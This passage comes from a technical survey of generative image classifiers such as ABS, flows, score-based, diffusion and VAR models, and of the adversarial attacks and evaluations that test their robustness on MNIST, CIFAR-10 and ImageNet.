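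An attacker may not need to differentiate through the search at all. At the best latent point the score is flat in $z$, so a tiny change to the image affects the score only through the squared error. This is a standard result about maxima, known as the envelope theorem, and for ABS it gives

$$\nabla_x\, \ell_c^*(x) = \frac{G_c(z_c^*)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The gradient is simply the difference between the reconstruction and the image. To reduce the true class's lead over a rival as fast as possible, the attacker subtracts one gradient from the other and moves the image along

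$$G_c(z_c^*) - G_y(z_y^*),$$

then runs the search again and repeats. The formula requires the search to have found an optimum, and the direction can jump when the best latent point changes abruptly, but computing it takes no more work than classifying the image.

Latent Descent is similar, but it moves along $G_c(z_c^*) - x$, towards the rival's reconstruction, and ignores the true class's. If a digit has a smudge beside it that neither decoder can draw, Latent Descent gradually erases the smudge, which enlarges the perturbation without favouring either class. The direction above does not change the smudge, because the two reconstructions agree there. An $L_\infty$ attack could follow the sign of the difference between the reconstructions, whereas the results for Latent Descent cover only $L_2$. The paper reports no attack that uses this difference, so it is unclear how far one would lower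 the 80%. The guaranteed radius would still hold, given a perfect search, but it is too small to ensure that figure.

Schott's team said it would release the architecture and trained weights so that others could test the model. Jonas Rauber, a team member, later published a complete reimplementation under the title *Analysis by Synthesis*. He believes it is equivalent to the original code but does not guarantee it, so an attack on the reimplementation is good evidence about the method but slightly weaker evidence about the numbers in the paper.

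### Taking the design beyond digits

ABS is hard to scale because it needs a separate VAE for every class and a separate search in each VAE for every prediction. For this reason, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* doubts that it suits large datasets with many classes. A preliminary version of ABS also labelled only 54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

Ju and Wagner extended the design to harder images with E-ABS. Ju's doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, describes one of the main obstacles, "out-of-domain reconstruction". A generator with too much capacity can produce images unlike any in its training set, so in a classifier with one generator per class, the cat model may produce a passable image of a dog.

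The safe radius shrinks as the rival's decoder becomes more versatile, because $d$ gets smaller. With $r = 2$, $D = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, as in the earlier example, the radius falls from 1.625 at $d = 6$ to $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$ at $d = 4$. At $d = 3$ the formula gives $0.5 - 3/5 = -0.1$, so no guarantee is left. The correct class also loses its lead on clean images once a rival can reproduce the image about as well.

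Complex images need a powerful decoder, or $r$ will be large even for the correct class. But a decoder that can copy every detail of its own class can often copy details of other classes too, which lowers $d$. On MNIST, with a latent vector of eight coordinates, each decoder could draw its own digit well but not the other nine. A latent size that achieves this may not exist for photographs.

The search at test time probably makes the problem worse. An encoder trained on cats tends to produce codes typical of cats, even for a picture of a dog. A search can instead select any latent point from which the cat decoder reconstructs the dog well. The only constraint is the prior penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$, and Schott and colleagues observe that on clean digits the reconstruction term mostly dominates the score. Dropping the encoder thus protects ABS from attacks on the encoder, but it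 also makes it easier for the decoders of the wrong classes to reconstruct the image.

According to the thesis, a method for suppressing out-of-domain reconstructions, combined with other extensions, allowed generative classifiers to move beyond simple digits to structured colour images while remaining robust. The thesis states that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, also require a better measure of how similar two images are.

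## Why robustness fades on photographs, and whether better generators restore it

Generative classifiers that label almost every clean digit correctly do badly on photographs even without an attack. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, GFZ and GFY get fewer than half of the clean test images right, and a preliminary version of ABS gets 54%. Even PixelCNN++, which Li and colleagues cite for comparison, gets 72.4%, about 20 points below an ordinary convolutional network.

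*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) traces the loss of robustness on photographs to the training objective, which gives the label almost no weight. A poor fit to the pixels cannot be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN++ models photographs well.

### Three bits out of ten thousand

Maximum-likelihood training lowers $-\log p(x,y)$, which is the sum of an image term, $-\log p(x)$, and a label term, $-\log p(y|x)$. With logarithms to base 2, each term is the length in bits of the shortest message that could transmit the image or the label using the model. A model that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth needs $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits for the label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at 3.47 bits per value, which one of Fetaya's models achieved, the image needs about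 10,660 bits. Predicting the label perfectly would therefore reduce the total by at most 0.03%.

Suppose that training has to choose between two invented models:

| Model | Bits for the image | Bits for the label | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,650.0 | 3.3 | 10,653.3 | 10% |
| B | 10,660.0 | 0.0 | 10,660.0 | 100% |

A scores better than B under maximum likelihood, even though A guesses and B never makes a mistake. Both totals round to 3.47 bits per value when divided by 3,072, so the usual measure of a generative model's quality would not distinguish them.

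Confident mistakes further reduce the gain in likelihood from learning the label. A model that is right and certain on 90% of images, but gives the correct label a probability of $2^{-50}$ on the rest, has an average loss of 5 bits per label, compared with 3.3 bits for guessing uniformly among ten classes. The ELBO of a VAE has the same imbalance, because its reconstruction term adds up over every pixel while the label counts only once.

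Fetaya and colleagues measured the effect with GLOW, a flow model. A flow consists of invertible steps that turn an image $x$ into a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size. Since $f$ loses no information, the likelihood has an exact formula and needs neither an encoder nor sampling:

$$\log p(x|y) = \log p(z|y) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or shrinks the space around $x$. The distribution $p(z|y)$ was one Gaussian per class, as in GBY. Because the likelihoods are exact, the failures can't be caused by a gap between the ELBO and the likelihood.

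| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST, bits per value | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Likelihood plus a classification loss | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Same, with the label in its own part of $z$ | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

The objective in the second row divides the image loss by the number of colour values before adding the label loss, so an error on the label counts about 3,000 times as heavily as before. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy by 26 points but made the image model worse by 0.07 bits per colour value, or about 215 bits per image. That is about 65 times the label's contribution under plain likelihood.

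PixelCNN++ behaved the same way. A version with one mixture component per class had only 25.5% accuracy when trained on likelihood alone, with a negative log-likelihood of 3.05 bits per value. Weighting the label heavily in training raised accuracy to 85.8% but worsened the negative log-likelihood to 3.34 bits per value.

The same arithmetic undermines the logit test, which is supposed to notice when an image does not fit its predicted label. To give one of ten classes a probability of 99.999%, a classifier needs a lead of about

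$$\log 10 + \log\frac{0.99999}{0.00001} \approx 14$$

in natural logarithms. (The paper's figure of about 6 is in base 10.) The log-probability of a whole CIFAR-10 image is around −7,400, and it differs between ordinary images by far more than 14. A picture of a cat with the label "dog" may score −7,414 instead of −7,400, which is normal for a dog. Fetaya and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of test images under the correct label and under the best wrong label, and concluded that the wrong pairs did not stand out as outliers.

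### A nearly perfect model with undetectable errors

These models were less robust than the off-manifold conjecture implies, but the conjecture concerns models that match the data closely. Gilmer and colleagues had challenged it in 2018 with a task whose two classes are concentric spheres. They found that a trained classifier could be fooled by a point just as probable under the true distribution as the original, so adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold.

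Fetaya and colleagues did not consider this decisive against generative classifiers. A rejection test uses the model's estimate of the point's probability, which can fall even if the true probability does not change. The spheres also never touch, so if a model gives one class any probability on the other class's sphere, one of the two KL divergences between model and data is infinite. By that measure, the model is far from the true distribution.

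They therefore built an example in which the model is close in both directions. Let $U(a,b)$ be the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin is between $a$ and $b$, in $d$ dimensions. The two classes are equally frequent, and the true distributions are

$$\begin{aligned}
p(x|0) &= \lambda_1\,U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_1)\,U(1,1+\Delta)\\
p(x|1) &= \lambda_2\,U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_2)\,U(2,3).
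\end{aligned}$$

Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are tiny, but $\lambda_1$ is much larger than $\lambda_2$. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and nearly all of class 1 lies much further out. A few points of each class fall inside the ball, most of them from class 0.

The model $q$ has class 1 exactly right. For class 0 it spreads the probability evenly over ball and shell together:

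$$q(x|1) = p(x|1), \qquad q(x|0) = U(0,1+\Delta).$$

In many dimensions almost all the volume of a ball is near its surface, so this is nearly correct. The inner ball contains a fraction $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$ of the volume, and the model therefore gives class 0 that much probability inside it, instead of $\lambda_1$. Bayes' rule then gives, for any point in the unit ball,

$$p(0|x) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}, \qquad q(0|x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_2(1+\Delta)^d}.$$

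With $d = 200$, $\Delta = 0.1$, $\lambda_1 = 0.0002$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.000002$, the true probability of class 0 inside the ball is 99%, but the model assigns it 0.3%. An attacker can take any class 0 point in the shell, which the model classifies correctly with certainty, and bring it into the ball by moving it at most 0.1 towards the centre. The true label is still almost certainly 0, but the model now predicts class 1 with 99.7% confidence. This attack works for nearly half of all data points.

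Neither likelihood test flags the new point. The model's density there is about 380 times its density at the old point, so the new point looks more normal than the old one. The new point's joint density with its wrong label is also far higher than that of a typical member of class 1.

The fit between model and data is nevertheless excellent. The proof bounds the two divergences by

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le \log\frac{1}{1-\lambda_1} \approx 0.0002, \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \lambda_1 d\log(1+\Delta) \approx 0.004.$$

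The general theorem allows any limit $\kappa$ on both divergences, any budget $\Delta$ below 1 and any level of confidence $1-\gamma$ for the correct and incorrect predictions. The construction needs a $\lambda_1$ with

$$\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^2\frac{1}{(1+\Delta)^d} < \lambda_1 < \frac{\kappa}{d\log(1+\Delta)}.$$

The left side shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows and the right side only in proportion to $1/d$, so the left side falls below the right once $d$ is large enough. Under the formal statement, the attack works with a probability above one third. Further conditions exclude trivial cases, such as data packed so tightly that a step of $\Delta$ crosses the whole distribution.

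In the numerical example, the ball where the model is wrong contains only about 0.01% of the data, or about five of 50,000 training points. Errors there barely change a measure that averages over the data. But an attacker can reach the ball from half of the data, because a small distance in each of many directions covers a large volume.

The theorem shows that a good average fit does not guarantee robustness in general. It does not show that photographs are arranged this way, and a perfect model would resist the attack because the true label in the ball is still 0. Fetaya and colleagues ask whether the weakness comes from the model or from the geometry of the data, and they cite ABS as proof that a generative classifier can be robust in practice.

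### The same attacks on digits and photographs

The experiments tested the flow models against Carlini–Wagner and the gradient-free Boundary Attack. The $L_2$ budget was 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255, about 0.13, on CIFAR-10. A marginal test rejected images with a low likelihood, using a threshold that accepted every MNIST test image and 78.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Each attack also had a version designed to fool both the classifier and the likelihood test. For Carlini–Wagner, the team added a penalty that grows as the likelihood drops below the threshold. For the Boundary Attack, they treated "rejected" as an eleventh class and started from a real, accepted image of the target class. The attack then moved that image towards the original while keeping it misclassified and accepted.

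The table gives results for the models with the added classification loss, as percentages of attacked images.

| Attack | MNIST, fooled | MNIST, fooled and accepted | CIFAR-10, fooled | CIFAR-10, fooled and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Boundary | 82 | 43 | 100 | 67 |
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at both | 100 | 17 | 99 | 6 |
| Boundary, aimed at both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

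On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, defeated the whole system on every image, even though the detection test was strict enough to reject a fifth of clean photographs. The same system would have appeared to stop 94% of attacks if it had been tested only with Carlini–Wagner, which uses gradients. An attack without gradients should not do so much better than one that has them, so the gradients must have misdirected the Carlini–Wagner search. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li's team had tested its airplane and frog models with Carlini–Wagner but not with the Boundary Attack.

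They describe their MNIST models as robust, which the table supports only in part. The Boundary Attack failed completely when aimed at both the classifier and the test, but the ordinary version, which an attacker would use instead, got 43% of digits past both. ABS kept 80% accuracy at the same budget without rejecting any inputs.

### Halfway between two photographs

The Boundary Attack moves from one real image towards another, so Fetaya and colleagues examined the images in between. They blended pairs of images from different classes in 100 proportions and computed the likelihood of each blend.

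On MNIST, the likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either digit, and the test accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the test accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, so an attacker could move from a frog to a truck without the test rejecting any image along the way. The CIFAR-10 blends were on average slightly more probable than the real photographs they were made from. This may be because averaging two unrelated photographs evens out their texture, which makes the pixels easier to predict.

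Nalisnick and colleagues reported a related failure in the same year. Generative models trained by maximum likelihood, including GLOW, sometimes gave a higher average likelihood to images from a different dataset than to images like their training data. A test that rejects only low likelihoods will accept such outliers. Li and colleagues knew of this result and suggested adding a second threshold to reject images with unusually high likelihoods, but left it for later work. That threshold would probably miss the CIFAR-10 blends, whose likelihoods are only slightly above normal.

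To find out what separates digits from photographs, Fetaya's team replaced the black background of each MNIST image with a shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit stays just as readable, but most of the pixels now have nothing to do with the label. Blurring the backgrounds made them easier to predict.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Strongly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
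| Slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Unblurred backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

The model with unblurred backgrounds classified almost as well as the MNIST model, yet it gave blends normal likelihoods, as on CIFAR-10. Low accuracy therefore does not account for the likelihood being a poor guide. Fetaya and colleagues attribute the problem to the large share of image variation that the label does not explain. Knowing that an image shows a 1 is enough to predict most of its pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat leaves open where the cat is, how it is sitting and what is behind it.

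This experiment is good evidence about likelihoods and weaker evidence about attacks, because the team tested only blends on the modified digits.

### A density too steep to be stable

Li and colleagues' argument for detecting attacked images assumed an accurate model, but the flow models of 2019 modeled photographs imperfectly. The theorem weakens that argument, because a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong on images an attacker can produce. It leaves open whether stronger generators are in practice accurate on those images.

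Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked a flow's likelihood rather than a class decision. They replaced the classification loss in PGD with the flow's log-likelihood and differentiated through the complete model. The attack aimed only to make a normal photograph improbable under the model, within an $L_\infty$ budget measured in brightness steps out of 255.

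| Budget | GLOW on CIFAR-10, bits per value | GLOW on bedroom photographs, bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |

Pope and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse. With a budget of 8, they could adjust an image of random noise until GLOW assigned it about the same probability as a normal photograph. In one example, the image's negative log-likelihood fell to 4.2 bits per value.

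They explain the first effect with a simple flow that fits a single Gaussian. If the covariance matrix is $K$, moving away from the mean by $\delta$ lowers the log-density by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}K^{-1}\delta.$$

A step of a given size lowers the log-likelihood most in the direction in which the data vary least. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 in that direction, a step of 0.1 lowers it by 50 nats. The deep Bayes decoders assume a standard deviation of 0.71 at every pixel, so the same step would lower it by only 0.01 nats when measured around a fixed reconstruction.

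Photographs have many directions of little variation, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A model that learns this well assigns a density that changes very steeply along those directions, so a better density model can be more sensitive to small perturbations. The predicted label changes only if the perturbation shifts one class's score enough relative to another's, but a lead of 14 units gives little protection when an attacker can move each score by thousands within the perturbation budget.

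### Score-based classifiers

Schott, who had led the work on ABS, also took part in a much stronger test. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a model that learns to remove noise. A gradual process turns any photograph into pure Gaussian noise, and a network estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density, at each stage. Integrating along a deterministic version of this process, from image to noise, gives the image's likelihood.

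They first considered one model per class, as in ABS, but each model had only a tenth of the training data and overfitted. They switched to a single network that takes the label as an extra input. To classify an image, they compute its likelihood under each of the ten labels and pick the label with the highest likelihood.

This classifier had neither of the earlier defects. It labelled 95.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 95.42% for a comparable discriminative network, and achieved a better likelihood than Fetaya's flows, at 3.11 bits per value. The trade-off between likelihood and accuracy is therefore not inevitable. In a test on 500 pairs of images, the classifier also generally gave blends of two images a lower likelihood than the originals, as it should.

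Zimmermann and colleagues then attacked the classifier with PGD on the cross-entropy of its predictions. They computed the gradient through the entire integral by solving a second equation backwards along the path, and checked it against numerical estimates. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a data-centre GPU, so they attacked only 216 images.

Accuracy fell to zero at both 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$. None of the 216 images was still classified correctly, so the true accuracy is very probably below 1.5%. The adversarially trained network cited for comparison kept between 66% and 83% accuracy in the two norms.

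This result is the clearest evidence that a better generator is not enough to restore robustness. The model was accurate, its likelihoods were good, and the attack used a verified gradient of the whole classifier. The model was also fragile without assigning implausibly high probability to blends, so that flaw cannot be the only cause of fragility.

The paper offers two explanations for the contrast with MNIST, neither of which has been tested directly. First, ABS compares images by Euclidean distance, which works tolerably for digits but matches human judgement poorly on photographs. Second, the latent vector in ABS has eight coordinates, so the decoder can produce only a narrow family of pictures, and this limits how much a small perturbation can change the comparison. The score-based model has no such restriction because its latent space has as many dimensions as the image.

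### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models are closely related to score-based models, but the best-known recent defence built on one reportedly gives the opposite result. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) claims 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, which is 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained network in its comparison.

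Their classifier uses a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the exact integral. It adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the image at many different strengths $t$ and asks the network to predict that noise, given a candidate label. The class score is the negative average error,

$$\ell_y(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $w_t$ weights the noise levels. The right label should help the network predict the noise. Before scoring, the system also adjusts the image to raise its likelihood, which is meant to carry an attacked image back to where the model is reliable.

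Chen and colleagues support the design with a theorem about an ideal diffusion model. For that model the class score becomes

$$\ell_y(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\Big\lVert x-\sum_i s_i\,x^{(i)}\Big\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where the $x^{(i)}$ are examples of class $y$, the weights $s_i$ add up to 1 and favour the examples closest to the noisy image, and $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ is the ratio of signal to noise. The ideal classifier thus measures the distance from the image to a blend of nearby examples, much like a nearest-neighbour classifier.

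The theorem implies little about a trained network, because the ideal model minimises error on the training and test sets together. It has in effect memorised the test images with their labels, so it can recognise slightly altered copies of them.

The empirical claim therefore depends on the attacks. The default attack used BPDA, which runs the defence normally but replaces the parts that are hard to differentiate with a simpler function when computing the gradient. The team fed this gradient to AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They also tried exact gradients, computed through the complete system, and considered BPDA just as strong. The gradients had very low variance, which they take as evidence against gradient masking.

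These checks are more thorough than those on deep Bayes in 2019. The classifier could plausibly do better than the score-based one because averaging over strong noise hides small perturbations, while the exact likelihood responds to every detail of the image. But the classifier also uses random draws and an optimisation loop at test time, both of which have repeatedly made evaluations unreliable. The tests covered 512 images, so chance alone could shift the result by almost four points in either direction.

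*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tested a diffusion classifier for CIFAR-10 against white-box FGSM and PGD and reported a lowest accuracy of 42.30%. The two classifiers differ in design, so this does not refute the 75.67%, but it shows that scoring classes with a diffusion model does not reliably produce robustness that high.

Diffusion purification gives a further reason for caution. This defence adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier, so it is not a generative classifier. Chen and colleagues lowered the accuracy of one such system, DiffPure, from 71.29% to 44.53% by attacking it with the exact gradient and a suitable step size.

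*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) then fixed the random draws during both the attack and the test, as Tramèr's team had done with GBZ. With the draws fixed, purification kept 23.7% on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes most of the earlier robustness to randomness that had interfered with the attacks, but considers the remaining protection real.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, excludes systems that rely on randomness or optimisation at test time. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), this is because adaptive attacks often break them and evaluating them properly takes a lot of computation. The competitive models in the ranking all depend on adversarial training.

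The 2026 paper instead uses diffusion models to improve that training. It trains a discriminative network on synthetic images from a diffusion model and aligns the network's internal features with the diffusion model's. Combining the two methods raised robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finished classifier contains no generator, so an attacker can compute its gradients in the usual way.

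### An autoregressive classifier, and a different kind of robustness

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built a classifier from a visual autoregressive (VAR) model. An autoencoder first turns the image into a series of grids of discrete tokens, from coarse to fine. The model predicts each grid from the coarser ones and the label, so the likelihood is a product:

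$$p(x|y) = \prod_{k} p(r_k\,|\,r_1,\dots,r_{k-1},y),$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th grid. One pass per class is enough, whereas diffusion classifiers need dozens or hundreds. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the improved version reached 89.3%, close to the 90.3% of a diffusion classifier, with 89 times less computation. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, reached 91.9%.

The paper's robustness results are for natural distribution shift, where the test photographs or drawings differ from the training images but nobody has altered them to fool the classifier. It reports no attacks with a perturbation budget, and so none that use gradients through the model. The A in ImageNet-A, one of the test sets, stands for "adversarial", but the set contains real, unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

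| Classifier | ImageNet, 100 classes | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 2.0% | 45.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a discriminative transformer | 94.2% | 21.7% | 52.0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 16.2% | 53.7% |
| VAR classifier, improved | 89.3% | 10.0% | 34.0% |

The VAR classifier beats the ResNet but not the transformer on ImageNet-A, and it does worse than both on sketches. The diffusion classifier does have an advantage on sketches, so Chen, Inouye and Gao suspect that this advantage comes from training on noise rather than from generative classification itself.

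Robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to natural corruption do not imply each other. The score-based classifier, which failed under every PGD attack, correctly labelled 76.2% of naturally corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network. Its advantage came from noisy images, which resemble its training data. Without them, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 80.2% for the discriminative network.

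In the VAR study, adding a little random noise to the image's features changed 69% of the tokens and noticeably changed the likelihood, although the decoded picture looked almost the same. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy copies raised the basic classifier's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%. If random noise can disturb the scores this much, a perturbation chosen by an attacker could probably disturb them more. An ordinary gradient attack such as PGD might fail to find that perturbation, because the step from features to discrete tokens has no useful gradient. An evaluation would have to work around that step before high accuracy under PGD could count as evidence of robustness.

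The study also found that a bigger generator did not produce a better classifier. The table compares four sizes of the basic model. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | FID | Accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 12.00 | 83.3% | 88.7% |
| Second | 8.48 | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Third | 6.20 | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| Largest | 5.26 | 65.0% | 71.6% |

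The fine-tuning raises an image's likelihood under its correct label and lowers it under wrong ones. It helped at every model size but did not stop the decline. Chen, Inouye and Gao found that the larger models predict the finer grids well from the coarser ones even when given the wrong label. The likelihood rises for right and wrong labels alike, and the few bits the label contributes matter less and less.

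## Later changes to training, inference and guarantees

Replacing the VAE with a more powerful generator did not make generative classifiers robust on photographs. Other researchers kept the VAE, or a model close to it, and changed the latent space, the dependencies between variables, the search for $z$, the encoder, or the training objective.

### Rejecting codes that fit no class

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, gave the VAE a prior with one Gaussian per class. The model has the same factorisation as GBY, $p(y)\,p(z|y)\,p(x|z)$. They used it for selective classification, where the system rejects an input if its code lies too far from every class's Gaussian.

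Suppose the codes of sevens centre on (0, 0) and those of ones on (6, 0), and the system accepts only codes within 2 units of a centre. If an attacker pushes the code of a 7 halfway, to (3, 0), the system rejects it. To get the label 1, the attacker must move the code at least 4 units. The decoder then draws a 1, which doesn't resemble the input, so a check on the reconstruction error can still catch the attack. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a conflict in the attacker's objective.

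They report that the system rejects adversarial images instead of mislabelling them, and has high precision and recall on ordinary test data. It can also recover a label for a rejected image by iterative optimisation, which resembles the search in ABS.

The earlier attacks on GBY suggest that this conflict depends on the data, because GBY's rejection tests worked far better on digits than on airplanes and frogs. A fair test of the mixture model would likewise need an attack that optimises for the wrong label, the position of the code and the reconstruction together.

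Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, applied a similar rule without a VAE. A small network maps the ten logits of an ordinary classifier to a new code, and each class has a Gaussian over these codes. The system rejects an image if its code is improbable under the best-fitting class. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, falling from 95.16% to 95.01% for one network. The looser of two thresholds rejected about 4% of clean images.

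Under a standard 40-step PGD attack, the rejection rate rose as the perturbation budget grew from 4/255 to 8/255, but Wang describes no attack aimed at the rejection rule. Because the generative part receives only the ten logits, an attacker who makes a frog image's logits match those of a real truck photograph gets the truck's label and probability. Feature matching worked in a similar way against GBZ on CIFAR-10.

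### A latent variable for the manipulation

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) changed the graph instead. Yingzhen Li had also led the deep Bayes study. The paper's model, Deep CAMA, treats an altered image as the effect of its label, a manipulation and everything else that shapes the image. The manipulation has its own latent variable, $m$, separate from $z$. If someone shifts a 7 sideways, the model can in principle explain the change as a manipulation and keep the label.

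This works only if $m$ can account for real manipulations without making every wrong class plausible. If $m$ can represent any change to the pixels, the model can also treat a 7 as a heavily manipulated 1, so the prior on $m$ must assign low probability to such a manipulation.

Zhang and colleagues added data augmentation and fine-tuning at test time, and report that their model is more robust to unseen manipulations than discriminative networks are. Fine-tuning complicates white-box evaluation because a perturbation computed for the original weights may not work against the updated ones. A full white-box attack would have to account for the update.

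Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, adapted the idea to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This is the work cited above for its claims about causal graphs, under its other title, *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*. The classifier receives both the image $x_1$ and its features $x_2$ from a pretrained VGG16, and its joint model is

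$$p(x_1,x_2,y,z,m) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x_1,x_2\,|\,y,z,m).$$

Without $m$, this factorisation would be the same as in Kingma and colleagues' model M2. One encoder gives a proposal distribution for $m$ from the inputs and a candidate label, and another gives one for $z$. Scoring then works much as in deep Bayes.

To avoid adversarial training, Zhao and colleagues train only on clean images and set $m$ to zero. At test time they draw $m$ from its encoder. In the published equations, however, no term in the training objective depends on this encoder, so it receives no gradient. The weights that multiply $m$ in the other networks receive none either, because their input is zero throughout training. If the code follows the equations, the encoder is still untrained at test time, and any robustness must come from another part of the system or from the noise that $m$ adds.

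The most accurate versions correctly labelled 93.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.9% of clean CIFAR-100 images. Versions that took their features from an earlier VGG layer were slightly less accurate on clean images but more robust. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 30-step PGD was above 80% at a budget of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1. At budgets up to 0.2, FGSM lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points on either dataset.

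These budgets are hard to interpret because the norm or the pixel scale may differ from the description. The paper reports using PGD with the $L_2$ norm, for which 0.5 is a common budget on CIFAR-10. An $L_2$ change of 0.05, spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, moves each value by less than a quarter of one brightness step. Yet VGG16 alone fell below 20% accuracy at budgets smaller than 0.05, a much larger drop than such a small change would normally cause.

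The attacks also gave inconsistent results. Iterated FGSM, which is nearly the same attack as PGD, could not bring the accuracy down to 40% within 30 steps on either dataset. Evaluators should investigate such a gap before counting the higher figure as robustness. Zhao and colleagues describe no averaging over the random draws and no attack designed for their classifier. They also use GBZ as a robust baseline and test it with ordinary PGD, although Tramèr and colleagues had broken GBZ four years earlier.

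Feature matching alone might not defeat this hybrid as easily as it defeated GBZ, because the classifier also receives the image. A frog image altered to have a truck's VGG features still has a frog's pixels, and the pixel reconstruction could expose the mismatch. That depends on how much the pixels affect the class scores, which the paper does not measure.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the robustness to interpretability. Two of their measures of interpretability are the size of a successful perturbation and the number of attack steps, so part of the correlation between interpretability and robustness follows from the definitions. For another measure, they remove the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important, retrain the classifier and record the loss of accuracy. The hybrid scores highest on this measure, at 0.74. GBZ scores 0.43, lower than plain VGG16 at 0.48, even though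 GBZ was more robust than VGG16 in their tests.

### Inverting a conditional generator

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, kept the search at test time that distinguishes ABS but replaced its ten VAEs with one generator, $G(z,c)$, which takes the label as an input. The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. To classify an image, the system looks for the best $z$ under each label and picks the label with the lowest loss:

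$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c\; \min_z \big[\,\lVert G(z,c)-x\rVert_2 - \beta \log p(z)\,\big].$$

Each search takes 200 gradient steps and starts from ten random points. The second term penalises improbable values of $z$. Without it, clean accuracy on MNIST drops from 97.5% to 86.7%, which is consistent with the problem of out-of-domain reconstruction described for ABS.

The table gives accuracy in percent under white-box attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Alirezaei and Tasdizen took the figures for adversarial training from an earlier paper, so the attack settings may differ.

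| Classifier | Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator inversion | None | 97.5 | 84.5 |
| Generator inversion | FGSM | 86.4 | 41.8 |
| Generator inversion | PGD | 85.8 | 36.9 |
| Adversarially trained network | FGSM | 94.9 | 73.9 |
| Adversarially trained network | PGD | 92.0 | 71.7 |

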